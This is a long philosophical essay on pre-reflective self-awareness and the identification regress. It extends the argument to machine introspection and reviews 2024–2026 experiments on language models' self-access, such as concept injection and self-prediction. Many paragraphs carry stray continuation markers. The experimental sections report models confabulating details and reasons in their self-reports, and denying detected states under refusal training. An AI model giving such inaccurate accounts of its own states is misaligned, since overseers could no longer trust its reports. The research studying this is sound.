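Schear also warns against the "refrigerator light fallacy", which is to conclude that the light is always on because it is on whenever one opens the door. Asking someone who is reading what he is doing might change his experience, so that he becomes conscious of himself as reading only then. Howell and Thompson make the same objection. Zahavi replies that this leaves unexplained how reflection could have such an effect. If experiences were anonymous and invisible before reflection, he asks, how could anyone turn to them, or come to regard them as her own?

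He points out that Howell and Thompson concede that a further mental state can't give an experience mineness just by being directed at it, and that the experience must already have some quality of mineness. This concession damages their position, because they deny that there is any mineness before reflection. Schear doesn't have to make it. On his view, mineness comes from the person's capacities, and the reader's experience was never impersonal, because it always belonged to someone who could think of it as his. People can turn to experiences they weren't aware of because a question can direct someone's attention to her headache, just as it can to a stain on her sleeve that she hadn't seen.

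Zahavi adds that if nothing in experience supports the judgment "I am happy", it is hard to see why a person should have any special authority about her own happiness. But her happiness is itself an experience, so it could support her judgment even if she was not aware of it before she reflected.

### An absorbed reader and a tired one

The appeal to description faces a different difficulty. Zahavi calls pre-reflective self-awareness a "subtle background presence", and people usually point out something subtle by comparing it with a case where it is missing. Schear finds such a comparison in Sartre. One reader is so absorbed in a novel that she is aware only of the story and its heroes. Another is tired after reading all evening, and the words tremble on the page and some seem to need rereading. She still follows the story, but she is also aware of herself as someone reading it. Schear likens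 this contrast to the difference between dancing easily with a familiar partner and dancing at a junior high school dance.

The tired reader isn't reflecting, because her attention is still on the story. So this comparison supports the existence claim, that some experiences involve pre-reflective self-awareness. But it does so by suggesting that other experiences lack such awareness, so Zahavi can't use the comparison to support his claim about all experience.

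Zahavi could say that both readers have basic self-awareness and that the tired reader also has, for example, a feeling of effort. This would save his claim about all experience. But then basic self-awareness would be absent only where there is no experience at all, and nobody can compare her experience with that to see what is missing. It is therefore unclear how describing experience could ever show that a feature belongs to *all* experience.

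### Some experiences or all?

The philosopher Daniel Wehinger is more sympathetic to the transcendental argument than Schear is. He thinks the argument refutes the view that self-awareness is a kind of perception, and perhaps also the view that it is a kind of representation. But he gives three reasons why the universality claim doesn't follow.

First, to stop the regress, a person needs to be aware of only some experiences as her own without identifying herself. Shoemaker concluded only that not every self-ascription could rest on an identification. She might have to identify her other experiences as hers, as Mach had to identify the man he saw in the mirror, and she could be mistaken about whose they are. In the earlier example of the borrowed sugar, only one neighbour needs sugar of her own for the loans to make sense, and the others can go on borrowing. Universal mineness would neatly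 explain why people don't make mistakes about who is in pain, but stopping the regress doesn't require it.

Wehinger's second objection is that the argument doesn't apply to dispositional accounts such as Schear's, or to Carruthers's theory that a conscious state is one the person is disposed to have a thought about. Shoemaker was arguing against people who explain self-awareness by an actual act of identification, which requires some earlier self-awareness. If mineness consists in what a person is *able* to think, there is no such act, so no regress begins.

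Zahavi and Kriegel reply to dispositional accounts on other grounds. They argue that every disposition depends on something actual, and that the disposition to self-awareness depends on for-me-ness. The principle is plausible, but what a disposition depends on needn't resemble what happens when it is triggered. A glass is fragile because of the way its molecules hold together, which doesn't resemble breaking. The woman's ability to think of her headache as hers might likewise depend on the headache, her brain and her command of the word "I".

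The third and most general objection is that self-awareness may belong to only some experiences, even if nobody can explain it in simpler terms. Castañeda, Henrich and Frank all use versions of the transcendental argument, but they deny that every experience is present to someone as her own. Castañeda wrote that there are "episodes of I-less consciousness". Frank describes waking from an anaesthetic to a confused mix of dull sensations, smells and perhaps distorted faces, in which the patient herself doesn't yet appear.

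A defender of universality could object that on this view mineness comes out of nowhere after experience has begun. Wehinger answers that if mineness is inexplicable, it comes out of nowhere on Zahavi's view too, when experience begins. Zahavi also has to attribute it to even the simplest experiences of any creature.

These objections count against inferring universality from the regress. But Frank supports Wehinger only in part, as Wehinger acknowledges, because Frank agrees with Sartre that all consciousness is aware of *itself*. He denies only that it is always present to someone as hers. Whether he accepts the universality claim therefore depends on which of these "self-awareness" means.

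### For me, me and mine

Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, separates three things that philosophers often run together:

| Term | What the woman with the headache is aware of |
|---|---|
| For-me-ness | Her experience, in a way that nobody else can be |
| Me-ness | Herself |
| Mineness | Her experience as her own |

Guillot argues that for-me-ness doesn't entail either of the others. A person and her experience are different things, so she could be aware of the experience without being aware of herself, and aware of both without being aware that the experience is hers. Guillot still thinks the ordinary experiences of healthy people have all three features, because just having an experience seems to justify a person in judging that it is happening, that it is hers, and that she exists.

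Zahavi replies that much of this disagreement is verbal. He uses "mineness" as another word for for-me-ness, and he agrees that for-me-ness entails neither of the other two features as Guillot defines them. When he runs for a bus, he attends to the bus and isn't aware of his experiences as things he owns. He thinks people have all three kinds of awareness together only when they reflect, so he regards his view as more modest than hers.

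Zahavi now distinguishes two claims. The minimal claim is that an experience is present to the person who has it in a way that isn't available to anyone else. The more robust claim is that it also has the "warmth and intimacy" that William James found in our own present thoughts. Zahavi thinks only the minimal feature is universal. But he wrote in 2005 that experiences are tacitly given as *mine*, so critics had some reason to think he meant more than the minimal claim.

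Philosophers still disagree about whether awareness of an experience is also awareness of a self. Zahavi says it is, because by "self" he means the first-personal character of experience and not some further thing that owns it. Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that being aware of a property of something is being aware of the thing. Miri Albahari, who defends a Buddhist view, thinks Zahavi's self is so thin that he comes close to denying that there is one. Zahavi accepts that this dispute is largely about words, but he keeps the word "self" because he thinks it would be more misleading to call experiences anonymous.

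### Can the thin notion stop the regress?

This modest notion makes the universality claim easier to believe but is less able to stop the identification regress. In the same reply to his critics, Zahavi still relies on that regress and stops it by positing a prior self-acquaintance that isn't awareness of an object.

To recognise himself in the mirror, Mach had to know something like "I have just raised my hand". If his self-acquaintance meant only that the experience of raising his hand was present to him in a way it was to nobody else, he still lacked a thought about himself. Every passenger on the streetcar had experiences that were present to them in this way. If the acquaintance included the thought that the experience was *his*, it was mineness in Guillot's sense, which Zahavi says people rarely have outside reflection.

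Zahavi could answer that the acquaintance isn't itself the knowledge but makes it possible. Then something else has to turn the acquaintance into a thought about oneself, such as the abilities that Evans thought gave people their grasp of "I". But the acquaintance may then be unnecessary, because those abilities might let a woman move straight from a headache that hurts to the thought that she has one.

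The thin notion does better against the consciousness regress, which concerns only how a person is aware of her experience and doesn't require an "I". But that regress begins only if people are aware of all their conscious states. Zahavi supports this premise by quoting Harry Frankfurt, who asks what it would be like to be conscious of something without being aware of this consciousness, and concludes that it would be a case of *un*conscious experience. Dretske would answer that it would be like seeing a tree. Frankfurt also compares consciousness to a light that makes itself visible along with the things it falls on. Lockwood used nearly the same comparison for the opposite view, that the light shows us only other things, so the comparison doesn't favor either view.

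### Is the subject part of what she is aware of?

Barbieri (2025), in *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, assumes that all unreflective experience involves pre-reflective self-awareness, and tries to argue from awareness of an experience to awareness of its subject without redefining the self. On the non-egological view, a woman with a headache is aware only of her mental state, and "There is a headache" would express her awareness. On the egological view, which Barbieri defends, she is also aware of herself, so "I have a headache" would express her awareness better.

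The argument depends on what a mental state is. Many philosophers treat it as a particular thing inside a person, such as a part of her brain in a certain condition. Barbieri prefers Michael Thau's notion of an instantial state. In this sense, the state of a tomato's being red is just the tomato's being red, not a second thing that makes it red. Likewise, the woman's headache is just her having a headache.

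1. In pre-reflective self-awareness, a person is aware of a particular mental state of hers.
2. This state consists in her having a certain property at a certain time.
3. So she is one of the constituents of the state.
4. Therefore she is aware of herself.

Barbieri defends premise 2 mainly by asking opponents for an argument. Everyone agrees that people have mental properties, but not everyone agrees that people contain further particulars that have these properties first. This seems reasonable, and it fits the ordinary idea that the woman, rather than some part of her, is in pain.

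The step from 3 to 4 is less secure. Barbieri notes that on some theories, events have the same structure as instantial states. If so, a postman's knock at the door consists in his knocking at a certain time, and he is one of its constituents. But a woman can hear the knock without being aware of the postman. Kriegel had similarly objected, in response to an earlier argument of Rosenthal's, that a person might be aware of a particular state without being aware of it as anybody's.

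Even if step 4 follows, it establishes only that the woman is aware of someone who is in fact herself. Mach was aware of himself in this sense when he looked in the mirror. Barbieri would need a stronger conclusion to explain how people think about themselves *as* themselves.

### What the believer already knows

In *Transparency and Reflection* (2024), Matthew Boyle uses pre-reflective awareness for a different purpose, to explain how a person can know what she believes by thinking about the world. A foreign-policy expert who is asked if she thinks a third world war is coming will consider armies and alliances, not herself. Boyle answers that when she judges that there will be a war, she treats the question as closed, and in doing so she is implicitly aware of believing that there will be one. He holds that reflection only makes this awareness explicit.

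This would support the dependence claim for beliefs, since the expert's reflection would rest on something she was already aware of. Boyle also wants to avoid saying that she *finds out* what she believes from evidence. If she reported her beliefs that way, he writes, he would "demand to speak to the believer herself" instead of her biographer.

Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, agrees with much of this but asks what kind of knowledge the implicit awareness is. If the expert already knows *that* she believes there will be a war, she needs the concept of belief. Boyle denies that implicit awareness requires this concept, because he wants to allow for people who can reason about the world but can't yet think about their own minds. If the awareness is more primitive, such as acquaintance, it becomes the basis on which she finds out what she believes, and Boyle is left with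 the kind of theory he rejected.

Roessler mentions the reply that the expert could have an implicit grasp of the concept of belief, just as someone who always uses "he" and "him" correctly might have an implicit grasp of grammatical case without having learned the terms. He doubts that Boyle would accept this, since Boyle thinks that people *form* such concepts on the basis of their implicit awareness.

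Roessler suggests that the expert's belief is "potentially reflective", meaning that she has the abilities she needs to say what she believes and nothing prevents her from using them. This resembles Schear's view, but Roessler says more about where the abilities come from. A competent thinker must be able to withhold judgment when the evidence is insufficient, which involves thinking "I don't know". She must also be able to answer someone who asks how she knows. So learning to judge well already involves learning to think about one's own knowledge.

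Boyle objects that young children can think about whether something is true before they can think about their own view of it. Roessler replies that both abilities develop gradually. Many two-year-olds use "I don't know" appropriately, though young children have trouble with conflicting evidence. He compares them to toddlers, who can walk, but only short distances and with help. This weakens Boyle's objection, although it doesn't show that no other creature could have one ability without the other.

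We learn little about the headache from either view. Unlike a headache, a belief about war is an answer to a question, and the expert can be responsible for it and give her reasons. Roessler leaves open how far his account extends beyond beliefs and intentional actions, and Boyle's argument about closing a question gives no reason to think that a person is aware of her sensations before she reflects on them.

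### What it would take to reach universality

The best route from reflection to universality is probably the one that Zahavi suggests when he says that people can reflect on any of their mental states. As it stands, his argument has a gap, because even if the woman can't reflect on a headache unless she was already aware of it, she might be unaware of headaches that she never reflects on. To close the gap, we need a further premise, which is the second one here:

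1. A person can reflect on an experience only if she was already aware of it.
2. Whether she was already aware of it doesn't depend on whether she goes on to reflect.
3. She could have reflected on any of her experiences.
4. Therefore she is aware of all her experiences, including those she never reflects on.

Premise 1 is the dependence claim, which neither regress argument establishes. Premise 2 is plausible. If her friend asks at three o'clock about her headache, the question can't change what she was aware of at half past two. Premise 3 is doubtful for momentary experiences and for those that occur in a dream or a panic, though Zahavi could appeal to retention in some of these cases.

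Premise 3 is false of creatures that can't reflect. Zahavi and Kriegel attribute for-me-ness to every creature with conscious experiences, so they would also need a premise that the experiences of infants and animals are like those of adults in this respect. A baby's pain may well be the same kind of state as an adult's, but if Schear is right that mineness comes from the capacity for first-person thought, the two pains would differ in mineness.

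Alternatively, Zahavi could leave reflection out of the argument and rely on Frankfurt's premise that an experience the person is unaware of isn't conscious. This would cover infants and animals as well as adults, but the premise is so close to the universality claim that the regress would add nothing to the argument.

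## What the argument requires of a machine that introspects

Whether a machine could introspect without any earlier awareness of its own states depends partly on what "introspect" means. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, use a deliberately broad definition, on which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour. The system doesn't have to represent these states *as* mental, and it may reach the information by inference. They imagine people who introspect through a mechanism that monitors their behaviour for signs of emotion and makes them literally see red when they are angry.

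Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that this definition is too broad to pick out anything worth studying. He compares it to "bistrospection", the representation of local restaurants in a way that can guide behaviour. Someone who looks up restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting, and so is an alien who mistakes a restaurant for a rival's fuel store, but studying one of them would teach us nothing about the other. Stoljar therefore adds that the states must be conscious and the process must be distinctive, meaning that it differs from the perception and inference we use to find out about other people's conscious states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) likewise argues that a machine needs privileged access to itself.

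Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, makes the related complaint that the liberal definition doesn't distinguish introspection from ordinary self-regulation. Her example is a smart heating system that tracks each room's temperature, adjusts it and sends updates to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures aren't mental states. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could be exactly the same in both cases, so the definition doesn't explain what is special about introspection.

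Kammerer and Frankish expect some philosophers to demand more than their liberal definition requires, for instance that the system can judge "These are my thoughts". They answer that anyone who insists on this can keep the word "introspection" for the richer capacity, and that the broader one would be just as interesting under another name. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but the regress arguments are about how anyone can know that a state is *her own*, and the liberal definition doesn't make clear whether a system has to know this about its states.

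Neither definition assumes the dependence claim. Even on Stoljar's definition, a machine needs conscious states and a distinctive way of representing them to introspect, but it needn't already be aware of those states. If introspection does require this prior awareness, one of the regress arguments has to show it.

### Two monitors

Suppose a computer is running twenty programs, called processes, that all record their workloads in a shared log. Process 7 includes a monitor that should slow it down when it is overloaded, and we can pretend that being overloaded is a mental state.

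The monitor finds the line "process 7 is overloaded" in the log. To respond correctly, it has to identify process 7 as its own. Another line gives process 7's start time as 9:02, but this helps only if the monitor already has the information that its *own* process started at 9:02. It can't get this from the log, because every line identifies a process only by its number. This is the identification regress, in which the monitor still needs some information about itself from elsewhere, however many lines it reads.

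Programmers solved this problem long ago. On most operating systems, a program can request its own process number without specifying a process, and the system returns the number of the process that made the request. The monitor can then match the 7 it receives to the 7 in the log. This match is an identification, but it relies on a request that can only return information about the process making it. As Shoemaker argued, any self-knowledge gained by identification depends on some self-knowledge gained without it.

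Now suppose an engineer gives process 7 a different monitor, wired only to the process's own load sensor and speed control. When the load reading gets too high, the monitor slows the process down. Like Peacocke's sea creature, this monitor has no number or name for itself and nothing to match, so the regress never starts.

The wired monitor introspects by the liberal definition, if we keep pretending that overload is a mental state. The log monitor is a harder case. Even before it learns its own number, it represents a state that is in fact its own, and it could use the information to send new work to other processes. If that is enough, the log monitor can introspect while in the same position as Mach looking at the shabby man in the mirror. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that the system must be able to use the information to regulate *itself*, a requirement that would fit most of their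 examples. Stoljar's definition excludes the log monitor because it would learn about process 8 in the same way. It also excludes the wired monitor, unless overload is a conscious state.

Language models may pose a less artificial problem for the liberal definition, because *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that they can contain, and sometimes use, information about their own errors that they can't draw on when assessing themselves.

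### If someone moves the wire

A technician now moves the wire from process 7's sensor to process 8's. From then on, process 7 slows down whenever process 8 is overloaded.

Something is overloaded, and the monitor responds as if it were the monitor's own process. The monitor has no way of representing process 8, so it hasn't confused process 8 with itself but has made the other kind of mistake that Pryor described.

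Evans and Shoemaker disagreed about similar cases in people, such as a woman whose nerves carried signals from somebody else's legs. As Zakharova explains, Evans thought that she wouldn't be sensing her body in the ordinary way, so her case wouldn't count against the immunity of people who do sense their bodies that way. Shoemaker thought that if such a case is possible, the ordinary judgment must depend on an identification.

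Shoemaker's inference doesn't seem right for the monitor. The wire has to be in the right place for the monitor to work, but the monitor doesn't use "this sensor is on my process" as a premise. Adding the premise wouldn't help, since someone could move the wire and leave the premise unchanged. The monitor could test the connection by starting a heavy task and checking whether the reading rises, much as Mach could have raised his hand in front of the mirror. But this works only if the monitor has the information that *it* started the task. A technician could also have interfered with the channel that carries this information, so the monitor has to rely on some connection it hasn't checked.

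So a source of information can stop the regress even if it could go wrong about whose state it reports.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes that a machine's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if "I" refers to the machine that produced the statement and the statement depends on the state it describes. If the wired monitor printed "I am overloaded" after the technician's visit, "I" would refer to the monitor, but the statement would not depend on its load. Before the log monitor finds out its number, its information does depend on its own load, but it can't yet put that information in the first person. A machine could meet both conditions without having been aware of its load beforehand.

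### A program that contains its own description

The internal regress seemed to threaten any act that fully represented itself, as Brentano's was supposed to do. But computer science shows that a complete self-description can be finite. Consider this instruction:

Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

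Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The instruction contains a copy of only its first half, which the reader uses twice. It doesn't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another full copy.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind, his second recursion theorem. It implies that whatever a program can compute from the text of an arbitrary program, some program can compute from its *own* text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the theorem to construct a program that recovers its own description and simulates itself. This program has two parts, a body that runs and a description from which the body can reconstruct the whole program. John von Neumann arrived at the same division earlier, when he asked how a machine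 could build a copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves.

This answers the internal regress better than the dot on the map of England, which was finite because it left nearly everything out. But a program that had to simulate its whole run before doing anything else would never finish, because the simulated program would first have to do the same. The program can therefore have a complete description of itself, but it can simulate only part of its run in advance.

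The Heidelberg School's objection is mainly about how a subject recognizes itself, not about infinity. Suppose that two computers run the same self-describing program and one of them is overheating. The description is true of both, so neither computer can use it to work out whether it is the one overheating, and both are in the same position as Lewis's two gods. A programmer can see that the description is of the program that contains it, but the program processes this text as it would any other. Barnden (2022), in *Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness*, notes that Frank wants a self-conscious subject to *know* that it is identical with its object, and a self-description doesn't provide this knowledge.

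It would help here too if each computer were wired to its own temperature sensor and could change how it ran by editing its own copy of the description. The description would then play a special part in controlling that computer. Evans might say that this is a large part of what it takes to think of oneself as oneself. Henrich and Frank would answer that the computer still has no conscious familiarity with itself, though their circularity argument didn't prove that it needs any.

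### Four sets of demands

The different versions of the argument would require quite different things of a designer:

| Argument or view | What the machine would need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification regress | Some information about itself that it doesn't get by identifying anything as itself | The wired monitor |
| Consciousness regress, stopped within a single state | Conscious states that each make the machine aware of that same state | No agreed example |
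| Husserl's temporal version | A continuing hold on its own just-past activity, as well as on what it was processing | A record of recent activity, at most in part |
| Dispositional view | The ability to think of a state as its own when the occasion arises | A monitor that takes readings on request, if it can also think about itself |

Only the demand in the top row follows at all directly from existing work. Nobody seems to have turned the other three into specifications for a machine.

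The consciousness regress doesn't apply to introspection in the liberal sense, since the wired monitor can slow its process down without anything monitoring the monitor. It applies only to machines with conscious states, and only if being in a conscious state requires being aware of it. Even then, a designer who agreed with Rosenthal could provide that awareness with a separate, unconscious state. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a state made a machine aware of that same state. Containing information about itself isn't enough, because the self-describing program does that.

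We can apply Husserl's version to a machine that identifies musical notes. If it stores the fact that C sounded before D, it can report that C has just sounded. To report that it was just *detecting* C, it must either infer this or have kept some trace of the detecting. Its designers could easily add a list of recent detections with their times, but each entry would be a present record of something past, and so more like the echo that Husserl contrasted with retention. If retention is more than a record, someone would have to explain what else the machine needs.

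The dispositional view requires the least to happen before reflection. Suppose the wired monitor takes a reading only when an operator asks how process 7 is doing. Nothing in the system registers the overload until the operator asks, but the answer is correct and involves no identification. A defender of the dependence claim can fairly object that an overload isn't an experience, so the example doesn't refute the claim that reflecting on an *experience* requires earlier awareness of it. But the example shows that the claim doesn't follow just from the need for self-knowledge without identification.

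### Do language models lack a subject?

Zakharova also has two arguments aimed specifically at language models, and both use materials from the identification regress.

One argument is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who persists from the state to the judgment about it. Each step of a conversation with a chatbot is a separate processing event, and parts of the same conversation may run in different data centres. Following Jonathan Birch, Zakharova holds that only a written record links these steps. Derek Parfit thought that a person continues to exist as long as her mental states are connected in the right way, such as by memories and lasting intentions. In Zakharova's view, rereading a transcript isn't the right kind of connection. She compares a chatbot's reports to the diary of a fictional character, which can be full of introspective detail even though nobody in it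 ever introspected.

The wired monitor counts against the general form of this argument. It could lose all trace of each reading before taking the next, and its information would still concern only its own process. Zakharova concedes that a subject might introspect even if it existed for only one forward pass, a single run of the network. Ismael, in *Responses to Symposiasts*, distinguishes a minimal notion of self, on which a self extends roughly as far as the information a system can use together in its inferences, from a richer self-representation that the system constantly updates. A minimal self wouldn't obviously have to last long. Zakharova's argument is stronger against reports about the past. A system that claims to have been confused since the start of a conversation needs some connection to its earlier states. If its only connection is the transcript, it knows about its confusion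 in the same way as any other reader of the transcript.

Zakharova's other argument is that language models lack immunity to error through misidentification. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) asked a model to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from text it had just written. Zakharova compares this to showing a woman a paragraph about elephants and asking whether its author was anxious. The woman might answer correctly, but it makes no difference whether she wrote the paragraph herself. The model could likewise have judged another system's text, so it makes sense to ask, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"

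She is right about this case, where the model is like the log monitor. But the problem is the source of the information, and a language model could have other sources. If its report depended on an internal state through a channel that carried only its own states, it would be more like the wired monitor. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition, requiring the state to influence the report internally rather than through the text the model has produced. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model meets the requirement, though Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims of introspection.

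This argument is also in tension with Zakharova's complaint about heating systems. If immunity comes from having information that only ever concerns oneself, a thermostat's sensor provides such information too, so immunity can't distinguish introspection from self-regulation. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) points out that people's sense of their own limbs is also considered immune, so immunity doesn't distinguish introspection from bodily awareness either.

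Zakharova could reply that only judgments can be immune, and that thermostats don't make any. On her reading of Shoemaker, a person who introspects must have concepts of herself and of the state she is in. This is a good reply, but it means that the important difference is the ability to make first-person judgments, as the dispositional view holds.

### A process that responds to its own causation

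Nothing in the monitors resembles what phenomenologists mean by pre-reflective self-awareness. Barnden's proposal about what that awareness could be in physical terms relies on meta-causation, in which one thing's causing another is itself a cause or an effect. For example, John's making Bill cry might make Mary angry. Barnden conjectures that a process is conscious if recent causation within it constantly affects what it does next, in a way that causation elsewhere doesn't. Such a process responds to how its earlier states caused later ones, as well as to the states themselves.

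This seems to start another regress. The recent causation that affects the process was affected by earlier causation, so there appears to be meta-causation, meta-meta-causation and so on. Barnden answers that these levels exist only in our description, and that there is just one kind of meta-causation, whose instances can act on other instances. Each moment responds to the stretch just before it, not to itself, and these stretches overlap. This makes his theory the closest thing to a physical version of Husserl's single flow.

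Barnden then argues that every conscious process is aware of its own consciousness. When a woman sees a rose, she is conscious of it because causation from the rose affects the process in this special way. Causation inside the process affects it in the same way, so he sees just as much reason to say the process is conscious of that too. On his theory, some of this inner causation *is* her consciousness of a moment ago, so the process is conscious of its own recent consciousness.

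This argument has two weak steps. Activity in the woman's optic nerve affects the process more directly than the rose does, but she doesn't seem to be conscious of her optic nerve. Barnden would say that she needn't notice it or have any concept of it, but that makes being "conscious of" something a very weak condition. The last step assumes that anyone who is conscious of a thing is also conscious of anything identical to it. In that sense, Mach was conscious of himself when he looked at the shabby man.

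Barnden thinks that many kinds of matter might support consciousness, but that a computer simulating a conscious process wouldn't be conscious unless the computer itself had the right meta-causation. If so, a designer couldn't guarantee pre-reflective self-awareness by writing the right program, because two machines could run the same program and give the same reports while only one of them was aware of anything. But meta-causation may not exist, since physics has no such notion and Barnden admits that adding one would be radical.

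Barnden's doubts about the dependence claim are more persuasive, and they don't rely on meta-causation. He grants that nobody could reflect on her mental states without some direct access to them. But he thinks people can also have unconscious thoughts about their own mental states, which would need the same access, and there is no reason to suppose that the access is conscious in those cases. So unconscious access might be enough for conscious reflection as well. Henrich would probably deny that an unconscious thought could be reflection, since he held that people reflect knowingly. But that is a claim about reflection while it is happening, and it doesn't establish what came before. If Barnden is right, a machine that reflects needs something like the wire, but the wire needn't make it aware of anything in advance.

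### Reflection without experience

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, gives separate criteria for pre-reflective awareness and for reflection. Pre-reflective awareness has five marks: the subject is awake to her experience, the awareness comes before reflection and grounds it, it isn't awareness of an object, it presents the experience as her own, and it flows in time. Reflective self-consciousness is the ability to make up one's mind and to answer for the result. For a machine, Rousse suggests four requirements:

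- It stores its claims as lasting commitments.
- It detects conflicts between these commitments, and between them and new evidence.
- It has a drive of its own towards truth, beyond producing acceptable replies.
- It revises a commitment *because* something has shown it to be wrong.

The requirement about commitments raises the identification problem again, because the machine has to treat certain stored claims as its own. If many systems stored their claims under their names in one database, each would face the same problem as the log monitor. A store that only one system could write to would solve the problem, as the wire did.

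None of the four requirements mentions experience. Rousse holds that reflective self-consciousness in human beings depends on experience, but reports that Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have speculated that a machine might have it without experience. Such a machine would be a counterexample to the view that *all* reflection rests on pre-reflective awareness. The dependence claim could still be true, since it concerns reflection on experiences and the machine would have none.

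The machine might not meet Rousse's own criteria, though. Rousse describes answering for one's beliefs as "giving a damn" about what is so, and then says that a system without experience couldn't give a damn about being wrong. If so, it would lack the required drive towards truth. Reflection would then depend on experience after all, but because caring about the truth requires experience, not because of either regress.

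## Experiments on self-access in language models, 2024 to 2026

Like the log monitor, a language model can learn about itself from text that anyone else could read. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether its answers about itself can also depend directly on its activations, the numbers its network computes between reading a text and choosing the next word. They can't find out just by asking the model, because it has learned from many human descriptions of their own minds and can imitate them whatever is happening inside it.

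### Predicting its own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to Singh and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did when given the same information about the first.

The first model apparently had another source of information, but it may only have been simulating its own answer. Similarly, if someone asks a woman which animal she would name first, she can try it and see what comes to mind. She doesn't have to identify anyone, because the answer she tries out can only be hers. This tells her what she *would* say, but not necessarily anything about the state she was in beforehand.

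Siyuan Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for why a model might predict itself better than other models do. Models predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. According to Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Song's group found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity explains.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can predict their own behavior without special training. In one of their four tasks, a model had to say immediately which side of an ethical dilemma it would take if it first reasoned about it in writing. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This result doesn't exclude Song's explanation. In one model, the researchers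 found that asking for a forecast spread attention more widely over the preceding text, and they conjecture that this led to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model resembled Boyle's foreign-policy expert, who can say what she believes about a coming war by thinking about armies.

In Comsa and Shanahan's experiment, a model estimated its own sampling temperature from text it had just written. Song and colleagues rightly object that another model, or a person, could make the same estimate from the same text.

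### Inserting a concept

To rule out such inferences, a researcher can change a model's internal state while leaving its text alone. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, did this with several of its Claude models:

1. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, called a concept vector, that represents bread.
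2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the concept vector to the activations at one layer of the network.

He used 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought *before* mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text. In one such case, the model first denied detecting anything, then said that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then broke off to report an injected thought about amphitheatres. Like Mach in front of the mirror, it had to learn about itself from something it could observe.

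Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Since the prompt was the same with and without an injection, the difference in the opening words of the answer must have come from inside the network.

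So the model had information about its own state that didn't come from its inputs or outputs. But it used this information unreliably and needed a lot of prompting. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. The model may also have invented many of the details in its successful answers, such as the claim that a thought seemed to "stand out unnaturally".

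Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model process the text as if the extra word were on the page. He injected a concept while models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often both name the concept when he asked what word they were thinking about and copy the sentence correctly when he asked for that instead.

He also ran an experiment on ownership, in which he set the model's reply to a word it hadn't chosen, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal states.

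Judging whether it chose a word is a more natural use of a model's self-access than reporting injected thoughts, but the judgment isn't immune to error through misidentification. It makes sense to ask "Someone chose the word 'bread', but was it me?", and the injection led the model to the wrong answer.

### How "no" becomes "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how this detection works, mainly in the open model Gemma3-27B and with 500 concepts. They concentrated on how the model gets to "yes", because it is unsurprising that adding a bread vector makes a model say "bread". They found two stages:

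- Soon after the injection, many "evidence carriers" become more active. These are patterns of activity that each respond to changes in a particular direction, and there are hundreds of thousands of them.
- The evidence carriers suppress "gates" in later layers. The gates normally promote the answer "no", so suppressing them allows the model to answer "yes".

When the researchers reset the gates to their values from trials without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The model's report therefore depends on the gates, and it can be wrong when something other than an injection sets their values.

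Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one was present. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, for which every stage of training is public, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it detects a thought is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information.

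Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first piece of text the model would produce, so it had no output of its own to consult. Three small open models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

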